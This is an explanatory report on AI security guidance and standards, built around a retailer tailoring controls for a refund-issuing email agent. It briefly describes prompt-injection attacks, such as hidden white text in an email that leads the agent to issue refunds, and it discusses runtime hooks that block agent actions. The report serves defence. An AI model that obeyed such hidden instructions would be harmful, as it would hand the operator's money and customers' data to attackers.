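In September 2026, OWASP announced four new sponsors for its generative AI security project: F5 and WitnessAI at the gold level, and Evoke Security and Mondoo at the silver level. All four sell security products. The same announcement introduced an expanded directory of AI security products and quoted executives from several vendors praising the project. The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP project, also seeks sponsors. OWASP lists the chance to "contribute to key insights on AI threats, risks, and controls" among the benefits of sponsorship, although anyone may contribute without paying.

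Such guidance may favour what sponsors sell, even if no sponsor asks for this. The retailer's £50 limit on refunds takes a few lines of code, so nobody gains much by promoting it. A filter that scans every incoming email for hidden instructions might earn a vendor a monthly fee for years. If vendors' staff write much of the text, they could give the filter three pages and the limit one sentence because they know more about filters.

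Vendors see attacks on many customers, so guidance written without them would probably miss some of those attacks. Open drafts let a rival or customer object to a biased passage. OWASP credits 83 contributors from 25 countries for the AI Exchange. They include employees of AI security companies such as HiddenLayer and Straiker, as well as people from banks, universities and an American national laboratory. The project tells contributors not to promote commercial tools and to disclose any connection with a tool or article they cite.

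The evidence on bias is limited and mixed. Prompt injection came first in the 2026 Top 10 because of the vote, despite a low incident count, and many vendors sell products that detect it. Vendors' staff could have influenced the vote, or practitioners could have had sound reasons to fear an attack that nobody can fully prevent. Excessive agency is better evidence that the list is independent. Companies such as Zenity sell protection against it, but it also ranked high in the incident record, and a company can reduce the risk by removing permissions, without buying anything.

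OWASP could test for bias by recounting the vote without the employees of security vendors. If the ranking barely changed, there would be little reason to blame sponsors for bias. Someone could also compare how often successive editions recommend specialist products with how often they recommend measures a company can take itself.

### How the AI Exchange reached the standards committees

The AI Exchange began as part of a guide to AI security and privacy led by Rob van der Veer, who works for the Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company. By May 2024 he had assembled 35 experts. OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* describes the aim as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". The Exchange's text has a CC0 licence, so anyone can copy, change or sell it without naming the source. A standards body can therefore use it without negotiating over rights.

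Van der Veer was also a Dutch representative in the working group on cybersecurity for the AI Act, which liaised with ISO/IEC on 27090. He brought the volunteers' text to the group. As he explained to OWASP's board, this arrangement depended entirely on him, and some participants didn't take OWASP seriously because it wasn't an official standards body.

In January 2024, OWASP applied to become a formal liaison organisation of CEN and CENELEC. European countries voted to approve the request after six weeks. OWASP could then see working documents, submit text and send other people to meetings, but it could not vote on the finished standards. The liaison only gradually reduced the dependence on one person. In July, van der Veer asked the board to leave him out of a new project coordinating OWASP's links with standards bodies, because he needed his time for the AI work. OWASP now also has a group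 for its relations with ISO. The group's purpose, according to OWASP's *ISO Liaison Working Group*, is to connect practitioners' guidance with ISO's policy frameworks.

By February 2025, the Exchange had contributed to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU's draft security standard, according to *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025). The working group had approved the EU draft and sent it out for consultation, and van der Veer proposed a press release for when the results came in. The Commission reviewed all the AI Act drafts that month and found problems with their scope and level of technical detail. Later that year it asked for further improvements to the security draft, which led to the rewrite. Some of the volunteers' text may not have survived. But the volunteers stayed involved, and 17 of the Exchange's 83 listed contributors helped review the EU standard in summer 2026.

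The Exchange's figure of 383 pages is the length of its own guide, not of its contribution to either standard. The draft of 27090 is 46 pages long, so the committee can have used only a small part of the guide or a heavily condensed version. Most of the public information about the contribution comes from the project itself. The countries' vote and van der Veer's place in the working group make his account credible, but they don't show how much of the wording is OWASP's.

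OWASP gained influence over documents that companies may have to follow. It also gained recognition, which it hoped would attract and keep members. Readers of the standards benefited from practical experience that the committees lacked. Van der Veer told the board that CEN and CENELEC had needed outside help with AI security.

The volunteers gave up control of the wording, so a committee can weaken a requirement or remove an explanation. The person who wrote it would then have to pay €233.60 to read the result. Because CC0 requires no credit, a buyer may not realise that a free text on the same subject exists. Drafts are also confidential, which makes it harder for an open community to discuss them as it usually would.

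The original text stays free, however. CEN-CENELEC's rules assign it the rights to exploit experts' contributions, and let contributors keep using their own material only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the joint work. OWASP had already waived its rights, so it probably had nothing exclusive to hand over. Over time the two texts will diverge, because the Exchange can change its guide every week while the standard stays fixed until the next edition. The retailer could then read the free guide carefully and still not know what the standard requires.

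### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals under the EU's law on public access to documents. That law requires the Commission to refuse a request that would harm commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

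The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that decision on 5 March 2024. In a 2016 case about building materials, it had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. People must be able to read the law that applies to them, so the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure. According to Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, such standards should therefore be available free of charge. The Court did not decide whether the standards were under copyright.

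The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once the standard is cited in the Official Journal, because following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only from that point. Until then, the Commission treats drafts, minutes and experts' contributions as commercially sensitive. The EU's AI security standard will therefore become free to read under the ruling only after publication and citation, when companies can no longer influence the first edition. The ruling doesn't cover ISO/IEC 27090, which isn't a harmonised standard.

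A second ruling extended the principle to some international standards. A Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted regulators to enforce EU limits on cigarette emissions. The law relied on measurement methods in ISO standards, according to IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy. On 21 April 2026 the Court held that people affected by such a law must have free access to the standards it refers to. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that the EU would bear the cost. If a future EU law referred to 27090 in the same way, the retailer could probably read the standard for free.

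Free access leaves a gap in standards bodies' income. *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, by KAN, a German body on workplace safety standards, reports that some countries are responding with public funding and others by moving into certification. Certification could create its own conflict of interest, because a body that earns money from certificates has a reason to write standards that call for them. The EU is also revising its regulation on standardisation, and Intellera Consulting and Fraunhofer ISI's *Review of the EU Standardisation Regulation* (2026) surveyed companies for that revision until April.

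The Court did not say whether the public may also see how committees write the standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, asking for minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations to be published. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission had pointed out that disclosing documents could affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. Publishing experts' employers, at least, would have little effect on sales, since people don't buy standards for that information.

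### What to leave out

Sales aside, security writers have another reason for secrecy, since attackers can read free guidance too. Suppose 1,000 companies run agents with the same weakness, and 300 would fix it within a month of reading about it. Publishing a working attack protects those 300 but exposes the other 700 to any criminal who didn't already know the method. If criminals are already using the method, publishing it still helps the 300 and adds little risk for the 700.

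With ordinary software, a researcher usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes once customers can install a fix. That works less well for prompt injection, because no complete fix is coming and a long delay would mainly keep defenders uninformed. Writers can instead describe the type of attack and the countermeasure, and leave out wording that works against a named product. The retailer's programmers need to know that an email can contain white text on a white background, but they don't need the sentence that works most reliably against their provider's current model.

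Authors can reasonably leave out other details, such as a victim's name. Test designers may also hold back some of their sample attacks so that developers can't train models on them.

Details that would be dangerous in a public guide can be shared within a closed group. In the US, companies in sectors such as banking have shared warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers since a presidential directive of 1998. Zenity reports that some of these centres already handle AI threats, but that a federal centre specifically for AI has stalled. A retailer with 200 staff may not belong to any such group, so the public guide has to contain enough detail for the retailer to act on.

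## Choosing guidance and fitting it to one deployment

A retailer that depends on public guides soon has more of them than its staff can read. OWASP published the 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The next day, the Open Secure AI Alliance presented a draft called SAFE at the Black Hat security conference. A week later, Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), a vendor's press release, announced another body intending to set standards for companies' AI. By September, OWASP had also taken over an Agent Control Standard for enforcing rules on agents while they run.

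Even ruling out a document takes time. SAFE stands for Shared AI Findings Exchange, and *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules* (Tarre, 2026) describes draft rules for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. Those rules could be useful after an attack, but they won't help anyone decide how large a refund to allow. The retailer might still open SAFE looking for settings for its agent, because *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) presents SAFE and the alliance's software as a framework for safer deployment.

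The publishers know about the problem. In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, SANS Institute, the Cloud Security Alliance and three other organisations formed MOSAIC, a group that coordinates their guidance and plans to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk. The group's project page, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, describes teams that combine incompatible approaches or give up on guidance. *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* (Poireault, 2026) quotes John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's generative AI project and admitted at a conference in June that "there is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again".

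There is less evidence about how much harm fragmented guidance does. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) blames it for real incidents. But it cites a survey about skills rather than guidance, in which 60% of organisations lacked the skills to defend against current threats and 27% had suffered breaches linked to such gaps. Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) warns that frameworks "often conflict" but gives no example. For most adopters, overlap is probably a bigger problem than conflict, because reading ten documents takes about ten times as long as reading one, even if they all recommend least privilege.

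### How crosswalks work

A crosswalk is a table that links items in one document to matching items in others. A company that already follows one framework can use a crosswalk to find which of its controls are relevant to a new risk. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ones from NIST and ISO, and to the EU's AI Act. If a volunteer needed ten minutes to check each of the 1,275 combinations of a vulnerability and a framework, a full review would take about 212 hours, and someone would have to repeat part of it whenever a framework changed.

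Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version, with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. Each file lists which controls from a framework address a given vulnerability. A reader can open the file for one framework, or tick the frameworks a company already follows and get a list of gaps.

OWASP's *OpenCRE* is a volunteer-run catalogue of common requirements, each linked to the relevant passages in many standards. Connecting 25 documents to a central catalogue takes 25 comparisons, whereas connecting them directly to each other would take 300 (25 × 24 / 2). OWASP Global AppSec Lisbon's *Project Track* (2024) gives the example of requirement 764-507, whose page shows how all the linked resources cover it. Users can also look up how any two standards connect, or run their own copy of OpenCRE and add their company's internal rules.

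OWASP SAMM, a model for judging how well an organisation builds secure software, already uses OpenCRE to link its topics to standards such as PCI DSS, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53. The AI Exchange released a test version of a similar set of links for AI security when MOSAIC formed.

### Following one link to its end

Suppose the retailer starts from "tool misuse and exploitation", the second entry in OWASP's list for agents. It already has to follow PCI DSS, so it opens the crosswalk's file on agents and PCI DSS. That file covers agents with access to payment systems and draws on six of the standard's twelve requirements. One of these, requirement 7, allows only those with a business need to access card data and the systems that handle it.

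The retailer's agent easily meets the PCI DSS requirement. It has a reason to use the payment system, and it never sees a card number because the system sends each refund to the card used for the purchase. But the agent would meet the requirement just as easily if it could issue refunds of any size. PCI DSS exists to protect card data, and a false refund doesn't expose any. Both items are about access to payment systems, but the requirement doesn't address the risk to the retailer's own money.

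LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, points out that an agent can misuse a tool and cause a financial loss while staying within its authorised permissions. This explains the mismatch, because a rule about who may use the tool can't remove that risk. One of the five controls LatticeFlow AI lists for the risk is to define and enforce a least-privilege profile for each tool. For the refund tool, that profile might be "one refund per order, to the card that paid, up to £50 without approval". This guidance leads to a setting that a programmer can implement, although the retailer still had to supply the details.

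Two items can also address the same topic but differ in strictness. ETSI's baseline standard and PCI DSS both require logs, so a crosswalk could reasonably link them. But PCI DSS requires merchants to review their logs, while ETSI only recommends analysing them. If the retailer started with PCI DSS and followed the link to ETSI, it would have little left to do for the systems that PCI DSS covers. A company that started with ETSI's standard might wrongly conclude that PCI DSS also lets it leave its logs unread.

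### Why links mislead

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), NIST's guide to making crosswalks, points out that many existing crosswalks show only that two items are related. A reader can't tell whether the items are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one is a first step towards the other. Such a crosswalk saves readers only "a little time", because they still have to read both documents.

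Their remedy is to name the relationship. One of the styles they offer uses five relationships from set theory. The examples below are invented, and the last column shows why the distinction matters to a company that already meets item A.

| Relationship | Item A | Item B | What is left to do for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A equals B | A person approves every refund above £50 | No refund above £50 without a person's approval | Nothing |
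| A is a superset of B | Log refunds and review the log weekly | Log refunds | Nothing |
| A is a subset of B | Log refunds | Log refunds and review the log weekly | The review |
| A intersects with B | Limit who can see card data and who can issue refunds | Limit who can issue refunds and how large they are | The limit on size |
| No relationship | Lock the server room | Limit the size of refunds | Everything |

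Some publishers already mark gaps between their own guidance and other standards. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27001:2022* (2026) gives a relationship for each row and marks the clauses of ISO 27001 that have no counterpart in its own catalogue. OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* uses notes headed "Gap" to show what linked standards leave out.

Scarfone and colleagues also warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. The possible difference is a weakness of any central catalogue, because a reader going from one standard to another through it always follows two links. If 90% of the links were sound (an invented figure) and errors were independent, both links would be sound 81% of the time.

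Percentages of "coverage" are even less reliable, because a manager could report 9%, 62% or 80% for the same systems, depending on the source and the direction of comparison. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, from the commercial service TheArtOfService, gives ISO 27001 9% coverage of OWASP's 2025 list for language models, because 9 of 95 ISO controls match something in the list. In the opposite direction it gives 62%, because 5 of 8 OWASP items match something in ISO 27001. (OWASP's list has ten items, but the service combines some of them.) dig8ital, a consultancy, estimates that existing controls cover about 80% of the risk from AI agents.

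Some of the links behind these figures are weak. For example, TheArtOfService links prompt injection to ISO 27001's control on managing passwords and other secrets. That control helps keep secrets out of the instructions an attacker might extract from a model, but it doesn't stop hidden text in an email from triggering a refund.

Entry numbers can also change meaning between editions. LLM06 meant disclosure of sensitive information in OWASP's first lists but means excessive agency in the 2025 edition, and dig8ital's February 2026 mapping still uses the older meaning. A cross-reference between two documents is therefore safe to use only if it names the edition of each.

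Nobody seems to have published a study of how often AI security crosswalks are wrong, or of how much the frameworks they link overlap. A small study wouldn't take much work. Two experts could independently classify a random sample of 100 links using NIST's five relationships, then compare their answers. If the experts often disagreed, readers would know to treat the links only as suggestions for further reading.

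### A selection procedure

The retailer can choose one list of risks, one set of controls and one template without comparing 25 frameworks. It can do this by answering five questions in order, starting with those that leave it the least choice.

Legal and contractual duties come first because they aren't optional. Besides PCI DSS, the retailer has to follow data protection law, which covers its customers' names and addresses. It probably has few duties under the EU's AI Act, since the Act doesn't treat refunds as a high-risk use. It should also check its insurance policy and its contracts with large customers, which may require a certificate such as Cyber Essentials.

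The organisation next identifies its role. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* distinguishes between companies that use a hosted model, those that run someone else's model themselves, and those that train or adapt one. The retailer uses a hosted model, so its provider secures the model and the servers. The retailer remains responsible for the agent's instructions, the data it looks up, its accounts and permissions, what happens to its output, and monitoring. The AI Exchange recommends recording these responsibilities for each component, because one product may combine all three arrangements.

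Some publishers write a separate guide for each role. The retailer built its own application, so it should use the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers* and skip *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers*. This separation saves less reading than it might, because parts of the two guides, including advice on documenting audit policies, are word for word the same.

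The type of system then rules out many documents. NIST's outline for predictive AI is a poor fit for an agent that reads emails. Both of OWASP's top ten lists apply, but the retailer can use the one for agents as its working list, because most of its possible losses come from the agent's actions. It should read the list for language models once and add anything missing to the working list.

The fourth question is how much time the staff have. The AI Exchange recommends the list for language models for quick awareness, its own guide for securing a system in depth, and the AISVS for assessing an application against technical requirements. If a programmer needs half an hour to decide whether an AISVS requirement applies and whether the agent meets it, all 191 requirements would take about 12 working days, but the 34 at Levels 1 and 2 in the draft chapter on agents would take about two. The retailer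 can start with that chapter.

Finally, the retailer should ask whether any outsider needs proof of security. If a customer demands a certificate, the retailer might choose ISO 27001. In *Does ISO 27001 cover AI agents?*, Rooney argues that a company that already has the certificate needs no second audit for its agents, because the standard tells organisations to choose controls based on their own risk assessment. Rooney works for a software vendor, but the argument is sound. However, because companies choose their own controls, a certificate doesn't show a customer whether the agent has a refund limit. If nobody is asking for proof, the retailer can spend the certification money on testing instead.

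The retailer ends up with OWASP's list for agents, the AISVS chapter on agents, and a one-page checklist of its own, in addition to PCI DSS. An American federal agency, by contrast, has to start with SP 800-53, and a company that sells hiring software in Europe would look first at the draft standard for the AI Act. A firm whose staff only use the assistant in their office software may need little more than OWASP's governance checklist and a policy on what employees may paste into the assistant.

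### Tailoring the controls

Tailoring means adding, removing or adjusting controls to fit one system, and recording the reasons. Removing controls is the easiest part here. The retailer has only one agent, so it removes the AISVS requirements on groups of cooperating agents, with a note to restore them if it adds a second.

The approval rule needs adjusting. At Level 1, the draft chapter requires a person to approve every financial transfer before it goes through. Approving the retailer's 100 refunds a day would take employees 200 minutes. The £50 threshold reduces this to 20 minutes, but the retailer then no longer meets the requirement as written. This is a legitimate choice if someone with authority over the money makes the decision and signs for it.

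To make up for the weaker rule, the retailer adds its own daily limit on the total the agent can refund without approval. Once the agent reaches this limit, an employee must approve further refunds. A lower limit reduces the possible loss but takes more staff time. The table assumes the 90 refunds of £50 or less average £20 each.

| Daily limit without approval | Refunds paid automatically | Refunds that need approval | Staff time per day | Most an attacker can take per day |
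|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 25 | 75 | 150 minutes | £500 |
| £1,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 minutes | £1,000 |
| £1,800 | 90 | 10 | 20 minutes | £1,800 |

The £500 limit takes 130 minutes a day more than the £1,800 limit, which at £15 an hour costs £32.50 a day, or about £11,900 a year. The lower limit reduces the possible loss by £1,300 for each day an attack continues. If one attack succeeds each year, as in the earlier example, the lower limit pays for itself only if the attack lasts more than nine days (11,900 / 1,300 ≈ 9.2).

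How quickly someone would notice a fraud therefore matters as much as the limit. If the bookkeeper compares refunds with returned goods only at the end of each month, a fraud could easily run for more than nine days, and £500 is the better choice. With reliable weekly checks, the retailer could accept a higher limit. It decides to start weekly checks, keep the £500 limit for three months in case the checks don't work as planned, and then reconsider it.

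### The finished checklist

Each row below lists an owner who can change the setting and evidence that someone else could inspect. The retailer, role names and figures are invented.

| Item | Owner | Setting | Evidence | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund size | Lead programmer | Up to £50 per customer over 30 days without approval, enforced in the payment system | Results of tests at £50.00 and £50.01 | AISVS draft asks for approval of every transfer; finance director accepted the risk of small refunds on 7 December 2026 |
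| Daily total | Finance director | £500 without approval; later refunds wait | Test with the limit already reached; daily total | None; review on 8 March 2027 |
| Destination | Lead programmer | Only the card that paid, and never more than the order's price | Failed test refund to another card | Closed cards: an employee pays by hand |
| Approvals | Customer service manager | Approver sees the customer, order and amount; each approval works once | Payment log with approvers' names | None |
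| Order lookup | Lead programmer | Only orders placed from the sender's email address | Failed attempt to open another customer's order | Gift recipients: an employee answers |
| Replies | Lead programmer | Only to the address on the order; links only to the retailer's site | Test email that asks for a copy to go elsewhere | None |
| Permissions | IT manager | Separate account for the agent; no vouchers or changes of address | List of permissions exported every quarter | None |
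| Refund check | Bookkeeper | Compare refunds with returned goods every Monday | Signed weekly report | Christmas week: check two weeks together |
| Model bill | IT manager | Agent stops at £30 a day | Provider's billing settings | None |
| Off switch | Customer service manager | Any supervisor can stop the agent and send emails to staff | Record of a drill every six months | None |
| Injection tests | Lead programmer | Repeat after any change to the model or instructions | Results, with the model's version | Provider doesn't announce minor updates: repeat monthly |

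The retailer can review the checklist in a short meeting, and a new employee could learn from it what the agent is allowed to do. It leaves out most of the AISVS, so the retailer should keep a separate file listing the removed requirements and why each was removed. Larger companies may want to store the same information in a form that software can check.

### What the limits leave

With these settings, an attacker who completely controls the agent can take at most £500 a day in refunds. If the Monday check catches the fraud, the total loss is at most £3,500. To take more, the attacker would also have to fool an employee into approving a refund or defeat the payment system. The attack would also be laborious, because collecting £500 in a day takes ten customer accounts with real purchases. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson, the founder of the language-model list, recommends designing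 on the assumption that AI will sometimes "fail or be fooled".

The calculation covers only refunds. Leaked customer data could easily cost more, and no refund limit would reduce that cost. If the agent could open any order, an attacker could keep asking it for names and addresses without triggering a refund. The rules on lookups and replies limit the damage to one customer at a time, and forging a customer's address gains the attacker nothing because the reply goes to the real customer. However, someone who has broken into a customer's mailbox could still read that customer's orders.

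A fooled agent could also send customers false information in the retailer's name. The retailer might have to honour a promise that the agent made by mistake, as Air Canada did, even if the refund tool pays out nothing. The provider receives the text of every email, so an attack on the provider could expose customers' data however well the retailer configures its own systems.

The daily limit creates a small new weakness, because an attacker who uses up the £500 early in the day forces every honest customer after that to wait for an employee. The retailer can tolerate slow refunds for a day, but a pharmacy or an ambulance service might not accept a control that an outsider can use to stop its work.

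### Setting priorities with a maturity framework

A company with several AI systems has to decide which one to work on first. OWASP published a maturity framework for this decision in June 2026. It gives each system two ratings, one of which describes the system itself.

| Rating | System |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval |
| AT1 | An assistant inside a vendor's product, which the vendor controls |
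| AT2 | An AI platform with access to the company's data that can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up without writing code |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent that the company built, with control over its identity, tools and limits |

The other rating, from 0 to 3, describes how well the organisation governs the system. At Level 0, nobody has recognised that agents bring new risks. Level 1 covers pilot projects without defined limits. At Level 2, the organisation has written policies, a named owner, human approval for high-impact decisions, and periodic monitoring. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, automatic policy enforcement, and a way to stop an agent immediately.

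The framework combines the ratings in a coloured table, where red means governance is too weak for the system. According to Poireault, a company in a red cell can either add controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions until the company's existing controls are enough.

The retailer's refund agent is an AT5 system. It had Level 1 governance before the tailoring, and the checklist raises this to roughly Level 2. Continuous monitoring would be expensive for a company with 200 staff, so it makes more sense to keep the agent's permissions narrow. If employees are pasting customers' emails into their own chatbot accounts, which is AT0 use with no governance, the retailer's next priority might be a short policy and an approved tool, which would be an inexpensive improvement.

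The ratings are only a rough guide to risk, because the AT scale mainly describes who built a system and what kind it is. An in-house agent that only drafts replies for staff is AT5, while an agent that pays suppliers, built by an employee without code, is only AT3. A company should therefore also estimate the most harm each system could do in a day, as the retailer did for refunds.

Nobody checks the ratings, either. Saleme argues in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis* that the framework needs a third rating for who has validated the claim. OWASP's crosswalk partly addresses this problem. Its scoring tool labels a result as unvalidated if it is based only on ticked boxes, and gives its highest label only when test results or similar evidence support at least 20 entries. Even that evidence may come from tests of the model, which wouldn't show whether the payment system enforces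 a limit.

According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the report that contains the framework cites recorded vulnerabilities and breaches for nearly every category of risk, while the previous edition, from 2025, described plausible threats. But most of the new attack data concern coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks. A company whose agent answers customers should give those examples less weight.

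### Signs of poor adoption

A company can download a good checklist and gain almost nothing from it. The easiest sign of this to spot is a column of ticks with no evidence beside them. If the retailer had written "refund limit: yes", an assessor would learn only that someone believed there was a limit. The limit might exist only in the model's instructions, and an attacker could get the model to ignore it.

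A checklist without recorded exceptions should also make a reader suspicious. General guidance rarely fits a system exactly, and even the retailer's small agent needed exceptions for closed cards, gifts and the Christmas holidays. If a company records none, its staff may be handling such cases informally, perhaps by sharing a password or raising a limit and forgetting to lower it. Recording an exception helps only slightly if it has no owner or review date.

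The clearest sign that a company has copied guidance without fitting it to its own system is a document that never mentions the system's tools. A policy might require "appropriate human oversight of AI outputs" but leave out that the agent can issue refunds. That policy would suit a hospital or a bank equally well. A manager can test for this by giving the checklist to a programmer from another team and asking what the agent could do if an attacker controlled it for a day. If she can't answer, the company has not yet fitted the guidance to its system.

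## Putting guidance into software

The payment system applies the retailer's £50 limit to every refund, even if nobody at the company remembers it. A written policy works only if employees have read it and have time to follow it. Safe defaults therefore matter most to organisations without a security specialist.

Programmers also rely on defaults they may not know about. For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two AI coding assistants to build the same web application without telling them how to secure it, then ran 33 attacks on the results. How well the applications withstood the attacks depended mostly on the web framework, the ready-made code they were built on.

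Experts can put guidance into software by publishing controls in a format that programs can read, which mostly saves paperwork. They can also enforce rules while an agent runs, which can stop an action, or give security instructions to coding assistants, which can only make safer code more likely.

### Control catalogues that software can read

NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of formats for storing security documents as structured data instead of ordinary text. NIST released version 1.0 in 2021 and publishes SP 800-53 in OSCAL. There are separate formats for a catalogue of controls, an organisation's selection from it (called a profile), the description of how a system implements each control, and an assessor's plan and results. An overlay can be written as a profile.

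The fragment below shows an invented control on refunds, followed by the line in the retailer's profile that fills in its blank.

```
{ "id": "refund-1",
  "title": "Refund limit",
  "params": [ { "id": "refund-1_max",
                "label": "largest refund without approval" } ],
  "parts": [ { "name": "statement",
               "prose": "Hold refunds above {{ insert: param, refund-1_max }}
                         until a person approves them." } ] }

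{ "param-id": "refund-1_max", "values": [ "£50" ] }
```

Because each control and blank has its own identifier, a program can list the blanks nobody has filled in and the controls without evidence. If NIST changes a control, an agency with 200 systems can search for the ones that use it instead of opening 200 documents.

However, the requirement is still an English sentence. Software can insert "£50" into it but can't determine whether £50 is sensible. A programmer still has to write the check in the payment system, and an assessor has to judge whether the evidence shows that it works. A program that checks the format also won't detect whether someone has described the system wrongly.

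OSCAL is most useful to organisations that maintain long security documents for many systems. The retailer has one agent and an 11-row checklist, so a spreadsheet is enough.

### Rules enforced while an agent runs

Many agent products have hooks, which are points where the product pauses before an action so that another program can inspect the action. According to *AARM and the Case for Standardizing*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, every major coding agent platform has arrived at this design independently. But a company that uses three products with different hooks may have to write the same rule three times.

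The Agent Control Standard is meant to prevent this duplication. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* explains that it defines how agent platforms provide hooks and how companies can enforce policies through them, so that one rule works in different products. The retailer's refund rule might look like this, in simplified notation rather than the standard's own syntax:

```
before tool:  issue_refund
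if:           amount > 50 and no approval on record
then:         hold, and ask the customer service manager
otherwise:    allow
```

BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* (2026) describes three layers in the standard: enforcing policies, tracing what agents do, and keeping an up-to-date inventory of agents. A simple deployment needs only a small mandatory core, according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*. Larger ones can add features such as tracking where data came from. This tracking could help against prompt injection by letting a rule treat text from a customer's email differently from an instruction by the retailer's staff.

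The standard appeared on 27 May 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The launch announcement, carried in 01net.it's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, emphasises that no single company owns or controls the standard. But TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* names two coordinators, Rock Lambros and Michael Bargury, who both work for the vendor Zenity, so the company probably had considerable influence over the early text. OWASP's takeover of the standard in September may bring in a wider group of authors.

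It is hard to find out who has implemented ACS. OWASP named no implementers in its September announcement. A roadmap in a copy of the project's repository lists sample applications for version 1, while Pillar Security's account covers version 0.1.0. Support for letting two common agent protocols refuse or modify an action is not planned until version 3. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor to demonstrate a blocked action rather than rely on a claim that the product supports the standard.

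Microsoft has a separate project with nearly the same name and the same initials, the *Agent Control Specification*. It describes a portable file that sets out when an agent's software must check a policy and how it enforces the result. Before acting, the software gets a verdict from a separate program. That program always gives the same verdict for the same input, and it "fails closed", meaning it refuses the action if there is an error in the check.

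The retailer doesn't need either specification for refunds, because it can change its own payment system. Either one would be more useful for a tool it can't change, such as a rented email service.

### Security instructions for coding assistants

The retailer's programmers might use an AI coding assistant to write the refund check. Most assistants read an instruction file in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, before they write code. Experts can put secure-coding advice in such a file once, and thousands of teams can copy it.

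The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a guide to writing these instructions in August 2025. Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that assistants learned from large amounts of code, much of it insecure, and that their results depend heavily on what the user asks for. One of the guide's sample instructions is to use parameterized queries, which prevent SQL injection (OpenSSF, 2025). The example below shows the difference this makes when the retailer's agent looks up a customer's orders.

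```
# Unsafe: the customer's text becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '{email}'")

# Safe: the database treats the customer's text only as data
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?", (email,))
```

OpenSSF advises teams to copy only the parts of its sample that apply to them, because an assistant may write unnecessary or incorrect code against attacks that can't happen. It also advises against telling the assistant to act as a security expert, since some experiments found that this didn't help or made the results worse. The guide is based on expert opinion and published research, and OpenSSF encourages readers to experiment.

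In October 2025, Cisco released Project CodeGuard, a ready-made set of security rules for AI coding assistants, and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. The project includes translators that convert the rules for different assistants. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Vibe Coding* offers a similar template, and Help Net Security's *Free AI coding security rules now available on GitHub* describes another free set, from the training company Secure Code Warrior. Many teams could still add such rules. In *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), only about 4.4% of developers' instructions for the Cursor assistant concerned security.

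### Whether the instructions make code safer

BaxBench, published by researchers at ETH Zurich and others in 2025, tests how well a model writes the server side of a web application. Its 392 tasks combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks. The test runs each program, checks that it works, and then attacks it. A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, but a program that survives may still have flaws that the attacks don't cover. In the original results, attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs.

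Those results may not hold for newer models. Models may also have seen the tasks in training, so *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that generates new ones.

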